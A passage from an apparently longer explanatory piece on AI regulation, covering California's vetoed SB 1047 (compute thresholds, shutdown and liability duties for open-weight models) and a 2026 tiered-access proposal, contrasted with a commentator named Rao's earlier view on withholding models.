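In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models, open or closed, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train, according to the California Assembly's analysis, and that took more than 10^26 operations, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Guide to SB 1047*. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25, so it would not have been covered. Developers had to be able to shut down the copies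 they controlled, but not copies that others had downloaded. They also had to take reasonable care that their models wouldn't cause a catastrophe. This duty extended to versions modified by other people, including strangers who downloaded published weights, unless the modifier had spent at least $10 million and used a large amount of computing on the changes. Answer.AI, a research lab, complained in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) that the bill never defined the difference between releasing weights and deploying a finished system. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the thresholds reflected the open-source community's concerns, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported. If Rao took a public position on the bill, it is hard to find.

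More recent proposals tie openness to test results. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of access, with open weights for models that developers have shown to be safe and tighter limits where there is a credible threat of misuse. Rao might welcome the testing, since he criticized OpenAI for calling a model too dangerous without enough testing. But he wanted labs to prove that a model was dangerous before withholding it, while *Beyond the Binary* requires them to prove that it is safe before releasing the weights. When the tests are inconclusive, as they often are in biology, a developer following Rao's 2019 standard would publish weights that *Beyond the Binary* would have it withhold.
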